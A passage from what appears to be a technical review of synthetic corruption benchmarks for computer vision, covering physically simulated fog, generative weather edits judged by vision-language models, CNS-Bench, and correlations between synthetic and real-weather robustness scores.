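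Human viewers have to judge whether the result looks real. *DesnowNet* (2017), a paper on removing snow from photographs, showed each survey participant 30 snowy images, drawn at random from synthetic and real ones, and asked which were which. Because of the random draw, the two kinds didn't appear equally often, so the overall share of correct answers could mislead. If 25 of the 30 images were real, a participant who called everything real would be right 83% of the time without detecting any synthetic images. A fair interpretation needs a separate error rate for each kind.

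Even then, such a survey measures only visual realism. The synthetic snow in *DesnowNet* comes from 5,800 masks that its developers made in Photoshop, without simulating falling flakes. If participants had mistaken all of it for real snow, the survey would have shown that snow can look convincing without physical simulation. *A-BDD* didn't use a survey. Its developers chose the settings by looking at small samples of images themselves.

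### Calibration against photographs of real weather

Realistic-looking rain can still be far heavier or lighter than the rain cameras usually record. To avoid this, *CrowdCC* compares its synthetic rain and snow with photographs of real weather from JHU-Crowd++, a collection of crowd scenes. It selects image statistics that distinguish bad weather from clear conditions: contrast and saturation for rain, and luminance and saturation for snow. At each of the three severities, the values for the synthetic weather must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those measured in real weather.

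This keeps even the strongest setting within the range that photographers have recorded, a limit that ImageNet-C's severities lack. But the condition is easy to meet, since a filter that made the picture a little greyer might land in the same range without drawing any raindrops. The two statistics also can't determine all eight settings that *CrowdCC*'s snow function has for each severity, which include the number, size and blur of the flakes. The check also doesn't show that model rankings carry over to real weather, as the paper acknowledges.

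Other results from the same benchmark leave it unclear how much the geometry matters. *CrowdCC* tested 26 counting models with 23 corruption types. Haze that thickens with distance raised the average counting error by 84%, the third-largest increase. The paper also calculated the rank correlation between each pair of corruption types, using the error increases for all combinations of model and dataset. Lens flare matched the haze most closely, with a correlation of 0.944. The lens-flare function adds a bright veil, a glow and a few ghost images, and none of its settings involves distance. A corruption without any scene geometry therefore ranked the combinations in almost the same order as the physically motivated haze. Part of the agreement may reflect datasets on which every corruption does more damage, but that can't explain all of it, since the median correlation between corruptions from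 different families was only 0.506.

### One word for several operations

Becker and colleagues point out that at least three research communities add fog to images. Developers of corruption benchmarks want to stress models, so they apply a simplified function with fixed settings uniformly to every image. Researchers who study perceived image quality include fog-like and contrast-related distortions because people dislike them, and they space the levels so that each step looks about equally large. Groups working on driving or aerial images simulate the scattering of light and can vary the fog continuously, for example by visibility. Foggy Cityscapes takes this last approach.

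Becker and colleagues propose a taxonomy that sorts image degradations by cause and by visible effect. The causes are the stages between scene and file: the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's image processing, and data transfer. The effects include noise, blur, weather and compression. Sorting by cause separates kinds of damage that look alike. For instance, blur can come from a badly focused lens or from software that smooths the picture, but only the lens blur depends on an object's distance from the camera.

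Becker and colleagues measured two functions named "Fog" on the same photographs, one in the style of ImageNet-C and one from a set of simulated camera failures. Both belong to the same group in the taxonomy, but their strengths differ, so the classification alone isn't enough for fog. In the table, a higher PSNR means a closer match to the original. LPIPS measures the difference between two images with a trained neural network, so a higher value means a stronger effect.

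| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C style, PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Camera-failure set, PSNR (dB) | 13.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C style, LPIPS | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Camera-failure set, LPIPS | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The fog in the camera-failure set is milder than the other fog at severity 1 but much stronger at severity 5, as measured by LPIPS. Its foggy images get slightly closer to the originals between severities 3 and 5 when measured by PSNR.

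### What the extra fidelity costs

The computing time can be small. Kar and colleagues needed 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor to refocus a batch of 128 images, against 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur. The software requirements are a larger burden. Fog needs a distance-estimating network, the lighting effects need the rendering program Blender and a mesh, and rain needs a particle simulator. The simulator may not belong to the group that publishes the results. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), for example, acknowledges Srinivas Narasimhan for permission to reuse his. Another laboratory would need the same program or would have to write its own, which would introduce small differences.

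**Unsuitable scenes.** A physical simulation makes sense only where the condition could occur. Ma and colleagues add rain and fog only to outdoor photographs, which they identified with the language model GPT-4o and then checked by hand. *A-BDD* starts only from daytime photographs in fair weather, because its methods don't work well at night. This excludes implausible images, such as a toaster in a snowstorm, but the fog and noise scores then come from different sets of photographs. To compare the two fairly, the tester has to compute the noise score on the same outdoor subset.

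**Labels for invisible objects.** Physically correct fog can erase an object completely. At 200 metres, fog with $b = 0.03$ lets through 0.25% of the light. The wall and the car from the earlier example then differ by less than half a brightness level, and rounding to whole levels can remove the difference. The car is still labelled, so the test counts an error if the model doesn't find it. *CrowdCC* therefore reviewed rendered images to make sure that the labelled heads were still visible. ImageNet-C's fog never erases an object this way, because it keeps a quarter of the contrast at every distance.

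Making synthetic fog depend on distance corrects its largest error but leaves others. According to *A-BDD*, Foggy Cityscapes lacks overcast skies, blur that varies with distance, and halos around lamps. *A-BDD* greys the sky, blurs distant objects in fog, adds reflections of the scene to wet roads, and uses Perlin noise to shape puddles on the street. Each effect adds new settings, and for most of them there is no measurement of the right value.

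Simulating more of the effects of bad weather doesn't necessarily make images more useful. *A-BDD* trained a street-scene model further on each of its synthetic sets and then tested it on images of real rain. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, was 50.7% before this training. The two best sets, with scores of 52.1% and 52.0%, contained only rain streaks under a grey sky, without the wet roads, lens drops and fog that the composite version adds. The best set from Albumentations, a general-purpose image library with much simpler effects, simulated fog and reached 51.3%. These differences are small, and *A-BDD* picked the best stage of each training run by its score on the same rain images, so they may partly reflect luck. The results also concern the use of synthetic images for training rather than for testing.

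### What stays repeatable

A physical simulation can still be repeatable despite these drawbacks. A tester can seed a particle simulator just like a noise function, and can publish the finished images. Ma and colleagues state that all their corruptions are the same each time when the seeds are fixed.

Uniform physical fog is in one respect easier to reproduce than ImageNet-C's, because it needs no random numbers. The photograph, the distances, $b$ and $A$ determine every pixel. With $b$ and $A$ fixed, the fog differs between two photographs only because the scenes differ. A developer can make the fog patchy by varying $b$ through the scene according to a random texture, but reproducing it then requires a seed. Unlike in ImageNet-C's fog, the thin patches would let more of the scene through.

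The distances are most likely to differ between laboratories. Changing the version of the network that estimates them, or the image size it runs at, changes the distances and therefore the fog, even with the same $b$ and $A$. The simplest safeguard is to publish the distance maps with the code. For 50,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, at two bytes per pixel, the maps take up about 5 gigabytes uncompressed. The same maps work for every severity, so other laboratories can also produce fog at strengths the original developers never tried.

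## Can generative image models add realism without losing control?

A physical simulation needs a separate program for each effect, such as the fog, the grey sky and the reflections on a wet road. A generative image model can add all of them at once when a tester asks for "a rainy day", because it learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, including some of rain. But the tester can't set the density of the fog exactly with a written prompt, and the model may also change other parts of the street.

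### How an instruction becomes weather

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix a photograph $x$ with Gaussian noise $n$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{k_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-k_t}\,n,$$

and teach a network to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. They do this for values of $k_t$ from almost 1 (a clean picture) to almost 0 (pure noise). To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, which a seed fixes, and removes some of the predicted noise in each of perhaps 100 steps. The rule for these steps is the sampler. The program also predicts the noise without the caption and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. The factor for this is the guidance scale, and a higher value ties the picture more closely to the text.

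A simple way to add fog to a photograph is to partly cover it with noise, then have the model remove the noise using a caption that mentions fog. At $k_t = 0.25$, the program halves the photograph's values and adds noise with a weight of 0.87. Large shapes survive, but the model has to generate new fine detail. More noise allows thicker fog but also more unintended changes. Other editors feed the original photograph to the network at every step, which helps it copy details. Commercial editors may work differently, but the tester always supplies a photograph and an instruction and gets a new picture back.

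A generative image editor repaints the whole picture, so it can add realistic details such as reflections on a wet road, but it can also replace a car with empty road. ImageNet-C's fog can make the car fainter but leaves it in place. Its severity levels are also more precise than a text prompt. Each one sets how much contrast a normally exposed photograph keeps, while "light fog" doesn't correspond to any fixed amount.

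### How realistic the edits look

Ruck and colleagues compared two rule-based libraries, imgaug and Albumentations, with four generative image editors on 40 clear-day driving images from ACDC. The editors were GPT-Image-1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Qwen Image Edit Plus from Alibaba and Flux Kontext from Black Forest Labs. Each method made fog, rain, snow and night versions of every image.

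Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then compared each result with its original. They were instructed to accept it only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The table shows the percentage of acceptances among the 480 judgments for each method. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published averages and rejection counts.

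| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 97.5 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini | 92.4 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| OpenAI | 91.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Flux | 73.9 | about 66 | 92.5 | 17.6 | 62.6 |
| imgaug | 61.7 | about 19 | about 8 | 15.8 | 26.3 |
| Albumentations | 64.2 | about 17 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Real photographs | 99.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 100 | 96.0 |

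The libraries came closest in fog, where lowering the contrast already produces much of the effect. One judge still rejected an Albumentations image because the fog faded nearby objects about as much as distant buildings, which is also the main fault of ImageNet-C's fog. Flux did well on snow but made many night scenes almost black.

The published 95% interval for imgaug's average is 22.5% to 29.9%, about as wide as it would be if the 480 judgments were independent. But the judgments are related, because three judges saw each image and every method started from the same 40 streets. The real uncertainty is probably larger, but still far too small to explain a gap between 26% and 95%.

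Qwen's edits match real photographs for rain and slightly beat them for snow, but the comparison is uneven. The judges saw each real photograph alone and assessed only its weather, while an edited image also had to agree with its original, which made the test harder for the edits. But the editing instructions specified visible rain streaks and wet surfaces, and the judges' guidance listed precipitation and wet surfaces as signs of rain. A real photograph of drizzle may show neither clearly. Ruck and colleagues say the edits may show more extreme weather than the real photographs. If so, a test made from them would overstate how often a model fails in ordinary rain.

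The judges also applied different standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 43.8% of the edited images, against 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o, yet it accepted more of the real photographs (99.4%) than either, so it may have detected flaws that the others missed. If only Gemini's votes are counted, acceptance falls to 85.0% for Qwen and 1.3% for imgaug. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 and 0.45 when each was compared with Gemini. The ranking of the four editors is the same whichever judges are counted, so it is more reliable than the percentages.

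Gemini accepted every developer's edits less often than the jury did on average, by 15.8 points for Google's edits and 23.3 points for OpenAI's. Its low acceptance rate for Google's edits is therefore weak evidence for Ruck and colleagues' suggestion that it was self-critical.

No people rated the images. Ruck and colleagues cite a survey in which multimodal models' scores for general image edits correlated with human ratings at roughly 0.72 to 0.94, but they warn that the correlation may not hold for weather in driving scenes.

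Their second measure doesn't rely on verdicts. A network such as CLIP or DINOv3 turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and similar images get similar lists. For each condition $k$, Ruck and colleagues computed the mean $\mu_k$ and the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of real photographs, which describe the centre and spread of a cloud of points. The distance from an edited image with embedding $v$ to that cloud is

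$$d_k(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(v-\mu_k)}.$$

Ruck and colleagues then subtracted the image's distance to the set of all bad-weather photographs, which removes much of what street scenes have in common. With CLIP, the average scores were 46.5 for OpenAI, 53.7 for Qwen, 57.8 for Gemini, 99.9 for Flux, 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for Albumentations. Real photographs they had set aside scored between 0.2 and 3.2.

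The distances support the gap between editors and libraries, but they can be badly misleading for single images. Some of Flux's almost black night scenes had distances of 92 to 142, while convincing night scenes from Gemini and Qwen, with street lamps and headlights, had distances of 337 to 406. The size of the DINOv3 distances also depends on the extra assumptions needed to invert the covariance, because there are only about 890 photographs per condition and 1,024 numbers per photograph.

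### When the editor changes the scene

Three language models classified the judges' written reasons for 1,036 rejections. For imgaug, 97.5% of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone. Changed content alone made up most of the classifications for only two of the four generative editors, OpenAI's (74.0%) and Qwen (66.7%). Gemini (58.2%) and Flux (77.7%) failed mostly on appearance.

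These shares are easy to misread because the better editors rarely failed. Judges rejected about 11% of OpenAI's images at least partly because of their content, and about 4% each of Qwen's and Gemini's. The figure for Albumentations is about 13%, although it can't move or delete anything. Its snow sometimes overexposed a picture so badly that the judges couldn't make out the objects.

A realistic image can still be useless as a test if its contents no longer match its labels. In one case, Qwen produced realistic fog that thickened with distance, but removed a black car and a white van from the street. If a tester reuses the clear image's labels, a detector that correctly reports an empty road gets two errors. If an editing model deleted 4% of all labelled cars, even a perfect detector could find only 96% of them. The judges compared whole scenes, so they may also have overlooked smaller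 changes, such as a missing pedestrian in the distance or a kerb that had shifted by a few pixels. Such a shift matters in tests that label every pixel.

Labelling images after generation avoids wrong labels, because the labels describe what the generator actually produced. For *WEDGE* (2023), Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues generated 3,360 driving scenes in 16 conditions with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, checked them for errors, and drew 16,513 boxes around the objects by hand. But hand labelling gives up the main labour saving of synthetic corruptions, and since these scenes have no clear-weather originals, a tester can't measure how much the weather alone lowers a detector's score.

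Other groups start from real photographs. According to Ruck and colleagues, Gurbindo and colleagues (2025) used InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, to add weather to object detection images, and the edits kept the content of the scenes.

### A severity setting for generated snow

Ruck and colleagues did not measure control. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) gave a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, a numerical severity setting. The model, whose weights anyone can download, generates each test image from a seed and the name of an ImageNet class instead of editing a photograph.

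With ordinary prompts, "a picture of a red fox" and "a picture of a red fox in heavy snow" can give two quite different foxes, even from the same seed. Dünkel and colleagues instead trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and condition. If $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, the adapted weights are

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

Training the adapter pushes the model's noise predictions for "red fox" towards its predictions for "red fox in heavy snow". At adapter strength $s = 0$ the generator is unchanged, and a larger $s$ should bring more snow. The image's layout forms early, so the program switches the adapter on only for the last 75% of the denoising steps. The fox then largely keeps its pose while the snow builds up.

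CNS-Bench has 14 conditions: heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorm and eight styles such as cartoon and tattoo. Combining these with 100 classes, 50 seeds and six values of $s$ from 0 to 2.5 gave 420,000 images. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors, and generating the images took another 350.

The setting $s$ controls the image less reliably than a number in a formula would. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each image matched the name of the condition, and raising $s$ by 0.5 improved the match only 73% of the time. Some of the other 27% may be CLIP's errors rather than the generator's. People could clearly identify the condition in 24% of the images at $s = 1$, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A score at $s = 1$ therefore mostly reflects performance on images with no clearly visible snow, fog or cartoon style.

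In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) limit severity differently, by restricting the random input of a snow and rain generator to a region of a chosen size. However, they use the generated images for training rather than testing.

A strong adapter can also change the image so much that it no longer shows a fox. CNS-Bench removes such images with a filter that combines four similarity scores. Two compare the image with the class name, with and without the condition. The other two compare it with its version at $s = 0$. The filter drops an image if at least two scores are too low.

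Dünkel and colleagues checked the filter against human labels. It removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their labelled class and 12% of those that still did. A filter that used only CLIP's match with the text removed 90% of the first group and 36% of the second. The images a filter wrongly removes tend to be the difficult ones, so a test without them makes classifiers look too robust. The human labels covered only snow and cartoon images, so the filter's accuracy for fog or sandstorms is less certain.

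Filtering left 192,168 images (46%), with 32,028 at each value of $s$. People checked 300 of them and found three that didn't show the right class. A label can be doubtful even when the object is drawn correctly. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that classifiers fail abruptly on cartoon images because they predict the ImageNet class "comic book", which is also a reasonable label for a cartoon.

### What the generated test found

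Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table compares five of similar size, all trained on the same labelled photographs. The last column is the relative corruption error, calculated as in ImageNet-C (AlexNet scores 1, and lower is better).

| Classifier | Type | Accuracy at $s=0$ | Accuracy at $s=2.5$ | Relative corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VMamba | State-space network | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
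| DeiT3 | Transformer, newer training | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Newer convolutional network | 93% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Older convolutional network | 89% | 73% | 0.790 |
| ViT | Transformer, older training | 87% | 69% | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space networks are more robust than the other types. However, the lead over DeiT3 is small and is based on only one state-space model. DeiT3 and ViT are both transformers, yet the gap between them is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so the training method seems to matter at least as much as the type of network. Some models also change rank as $s$ changes.

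Pretraining also made a large difference. Pretraining the ViT on a larger labelled dataset reduced its error from 0.926 to 0.722. DINOv1 and MoCov3, two methods that learn from unlabelled images, reduced it further, even though they used only the smaller dataset. MAE, which also learns from unlabelled images, gave an error of 0.732, no better than pretraining on the larger labelled dataset.

### Does the generator cause the errors?

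A classifier may fail on a generated image of an animal in snow because of odd-looking fur rather than the snow. Image generation does cause some errors itself. ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of Stable Diffusion images with no snow or other added condition, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues adjusted the generator's internal description of each class to match ImageNet's photographs.

CNS-Bench uses unshifted images from the same generator as its baseline. After filtering, ResNet-50 classifies 91% of these correctly, compared with 72% of images shifted at $s = 2.5$. Taking the difference removes the effect of artefacts that are equally strong in both sets, but not of artefacts that grow with $s$. Such artefacts are plausible because a larger $s$ moves the generator's weights further from their trained values.

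An adapter for a harmless change would make a better control. Suppose an adapter for "in the afternoon" lowered accuracy by 5 points at the same $s$ at which snow lowered it by 15. Then roughly 10 of the 15 points would be due to the snow. With an image editor, the tester could have the clear scene repainted without changing the weather, then run the model on the result. If the model misses pedestrians there too, the fog isn't the only cause of its errors.

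Some evidence suggests that the generated images contain more than artefacts. Dünkel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The generated styles must therefore share something with real ones. ImageNet-R doesn't test weather, so we can infer little from this result about the generated snow.

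Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with real photographs from OOD-CV, a dataset with ten object classes. A ResNet-50 trained on those classes scored around 95% on the generated images up to $s = 1.5$. On real photographs it scored 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog, though only 24 photographs showed fog. The generated images remained easier even at higher values of $s$, so artefacts evidently don't make them harder than real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the OOD-CV photographs, such as poor quality and partly hidden objects. The generated objects may also be unusually typical and well placed.

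The filter could favour some models over others. It keeps images that CLIP and a network called DINOv2 still score as similar to the class name or to the unshifted version. This removes images that these networks handle poorly, but the filter has no such rule for ResNet or ConvNeXt. The ten lowest relative corruption errors all belong to versions of CLIP or DINOv2. These models may simply be more robust, since their developers trained them on far more pictures, but a fair comparison would need a filter built from other networks, or human checks of every image.

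### Repeating a test after the generator has gone

To regenerate an image exactly, a laboratory needs the same model weights, adapters, prompt, seed, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale. Dünkel and colleagues report using the DDIM sampler with 100 steps, a guidance scale of 7.5 and seeds 1 to 50. For a side experiment with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they switched to a faster sampler with 20 steps, which would produce different images from the same seeds. Even with identical settings, two graphics processors can round numbers differently, and these differences can build up over the steps.

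Publishing the finished images with checked labels avoids these problems. Dünkel and colleagues published theirs, along with the adapters. They did not release all the rejected images, so another group that wants to try a different filter has to generate them again. They also say they won't keep older versions if they correct the dataset. Papers that use CNS-Bench should therefore give a checksum of the files.

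Ruck and colleagues published their instructions but reported no seeds or sampler settings for the editors. At least two of those editors run on their owners' servers, where outsiders can't inspect or copy the weights. The owner may also replace the model behind a general name such as "chatgpt-image-latest". Using a dated version reduces this risk, but only while the owner still offers it.

These models may not stay available for long. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before it retires an image model. It plans to shut down gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the date of the model's dated version, 21 April 2026. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists 2 October 2026 as the earliest possible shutdown date for the image version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is probably the model that Ruck and colleagues used. Google has also deprecated that model's successor, Gemini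 3.1 Flash Image, but hasn't announced a shutdown date.

The panel of judges is just as temporary. OpenAI plans to retire its remaining listed GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027, and Google could retire Gemini 2.5 Pro as early as 16 October 2026. Once either is retired, nobody can use the same three judges to evaluate a new editor's images.

DALL-E 2, which generated the images in *WEDGE*, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gave 12 May 2026 as its shutdown date, and Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* confirms that developers lost access. Anyone can still test a detector on the 3,360 saved scenes, but nobody can use the same model to add a seventeenth condition or more foggy roads. If a new generator supplied them, detectors might score lower because of its style rather than the weather. Testers could check for this by also recreating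 the old conditions with the new generator and seeing whether detectors score about the same on both versions.

Users can also lose a means of control when a model is replaced. In the forum post *Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30* (2026), a developer reports that Google was withdrawing a model that accepted masks, which mark the area to edit. The suggested replacement didn't appear to accept them. In a corruption test that adds fog, a mask could prevent the model from repainting a labelled car, but the car would then have no fog in front of it.

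Researchers can extend a benchmark for longer if the image model's weights are open. Years from now, a laboratory that keeps copies of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the adapters and the software can generate snow at $s = 1.25$ or train an adapter for a new condition. It will still have to filter the new images and check their labels.

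## Do scores on synthetic corruptions predict performance in real conditions?

Researchers can measure predictive validity by scoring the same models twice, once on synthetic corruptions and once on real photographs of fog, snow or blur. If model $i$ scores $s_i$ on the synthetic test and $q_i$ on the real one, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\;\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}},$$

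where $\bar s$ and $\bar q$ are the averages over all models. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they show no linear trend.

A high correlation between synthetic and real scores helps a buyer choose a model, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail in real conditions. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% in synthetic fog, and 45%, 40% and 35% in real fog. The correlation is 1, and the same model is best in both. But an engineer who expects that model to be 70% accurate in real fog will overestimate its accuracy by 25 points.

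### Why clean accuracy has to be taken into account

Good models tend to do well on every test, and this alone can produce a high correlation between synthetic and real scores. The 23 open models in *GRAPE-Bench* answered the same questions about clean and corrupted videos. Their accuracies on the two versions have a correlation of 0.99, calculated from the published figures. Corruption lowers each model's accuracy by 7.8 to 11.4 points, while clean accuracy ranges from 65% to 88%, so the models rank almost the same on corrupted video as on clean video. The corrupted-video ranking would also correlate with any real-weather test on which generally capable models do well, even if the synthetic rain had nothing in common with real rain.

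Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a harder one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second still scores higher on the harder test, but it lost 14 points while the first lost only 5.

To separate robustness from general ability, they first work out what accuracy to expect on the harder test. They plot 78 ordinary ImageNet models by their accuracy on both tests and fit a line, which gives an expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any standard accuracy $x$. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

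$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the harder one.

A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line but about 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

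### The dispute over ImageNet classifiers

Taori and colleagues used effective robustness to test whether models that resist synthetic corruptions also perform better on unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet's. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected by the same procedure as ImageNet. For ordinary models, clean accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly, without any corruption test. Among the other models, which had special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

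The result was similar for the other natural test sets. Scores on some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur didn't gain much effective robustness on the new photo collections, so the correlation doesn't mean that resistance to blur caused effective robustness.

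This is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. It is much weaker evidence about weather, because none of the seven natural test sets focused on bad-weather photographs. They contained new photographs of familiar classes, objects in varied scenes, neighbouring video frames, and pictures chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. A model could classify images with synthetic and real fog very well and still gain nothing on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues point out that particular synthetic corruptions may still predict particular natural ones.

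Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested one such pair. They searched the photo site Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. They compared ten models on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four types of blur. Some models were trained with AugMix, which combines simple image changes at random, or with DeepAugment, which passes training images through a second network with randomly altered weights and signals. The table shows error rates in percent for seven of the ten models.

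| Model | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with pretraining on more classes | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Across all ten models, errors on synthetic and real blur have a correlation of 0.87. Clean accuracy can't explain this correlation. Excluding the adversarially trained model, whose clean error is almost twice that of any other model, the remaining nine have clean errors within four points of each other. Among these nine, error on synthetic blur has a correlation of 0.94 with error on real blur, but only 0.02 with clean error. The model that combines AugMix and DeepAugment has a slightly higher error than the plain ResNet-50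 on clean images, but its error on real blur is seven points lower.

The size of the improvement carries over less well. That combination cuts the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. Across the nine models, each point of improvement on synthetic blur corresponds to about a third of a point on real blur. Small differences in the table are also unreliable, because an error rate near 50% on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of 1.6 points. Four models have real-blur errors between 54.2% and 54.8%, and a different 1,000 pictures could easily reorder them.

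Results from one kind of corruption are too narrow to support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim of "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. In another experiment in the same paper, they trained classifiers on shopfronts from Google StreetView in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on shopfronts in France. The error of a ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. The best augmentation method, AugMix, only brought it down to 55.4%, so training that helps with blur evidently doesn't help much when buildings look different.

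The two groups' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' set of artistic renditions, and found that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on it. Resistance to synthetic corruptions seems to carry over to changes in texture and fine detail, but hardly at all to changes in what is photographed.

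In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by choosing corruptions more carefully. They sorted corruptions into categories by how much robustness to one overlaps with robustness to another. They concluded that how well a benchmark predicts robustness to natural shifts depends on how many categories it covers, how evenly it covers them, and how many corruptions it contains. They used these findings to build a benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat.

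Laugros and colleagues designed the method to make corruption scores correlate better with robustness to real-world shifts. However, choosing corruptions for their correlation with known results is generally risky. A designer can pick six corruptions from a list of 24 in 134,596 ways, and with results from only a few dozen models, some of those sets will correlate well by luck. Rules about categories reduce this risk, but a proper check requires a natural test set that was not used in the design.

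### Street scenes in real weather

The most direct test for weather is *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Agnihotri and colleagues. The models tested label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or person. All were trained on Cityscapes, which contains 5,000 street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

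For the synthetic test, Agnihotri and colleagues applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruption types to the Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3 because earlier work on object detection had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, which contains photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The main score was the mean intersection over union. This is the area where the prediction and the true label agree, divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

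The last column of the table gives an approximate 95% interval for $r$, calculated as if the study had tested 26 independent models. The usual method converts $r$ to $\operatorname{artanh} r$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models, and converts both results back.

| Synthetic score | Real score | Correlation | Approximate interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of 15 corruption types | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
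| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The overall result doesn't depend much on how the scores are calculated. When Agnihotri and colleagues used each model's worst result across the fifteen corruption types instead of its mean, the correlation with ACDC was slightly higher. With two other measures of accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.688 to 0.858.

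The study concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The first claim holds for the average and for snow, but not for fog or night. The study can't compare synthetic rain with real rain, because ImageNet-C has no rain among its fifteen corruption types. The correlations don't support the second claim, for several reasons.

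**Many of the models share an architecture.** The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features from the image) for Cityscapes, but they come from only seven architectures. Six of the combinations are different sizes of SegFormer, and five are different sizes of InternImage. Models with the same architecture tend to have similar strengths, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

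Families can also create a correlation by themselves. Suppose half the models belong to an older generation and half to a newer one, and the newer ones are better on both tests by $d$ standard deviations, measured within a generation. Even if the synthetic score predicts nothing within either generation, the overall correlation is

$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}.$$

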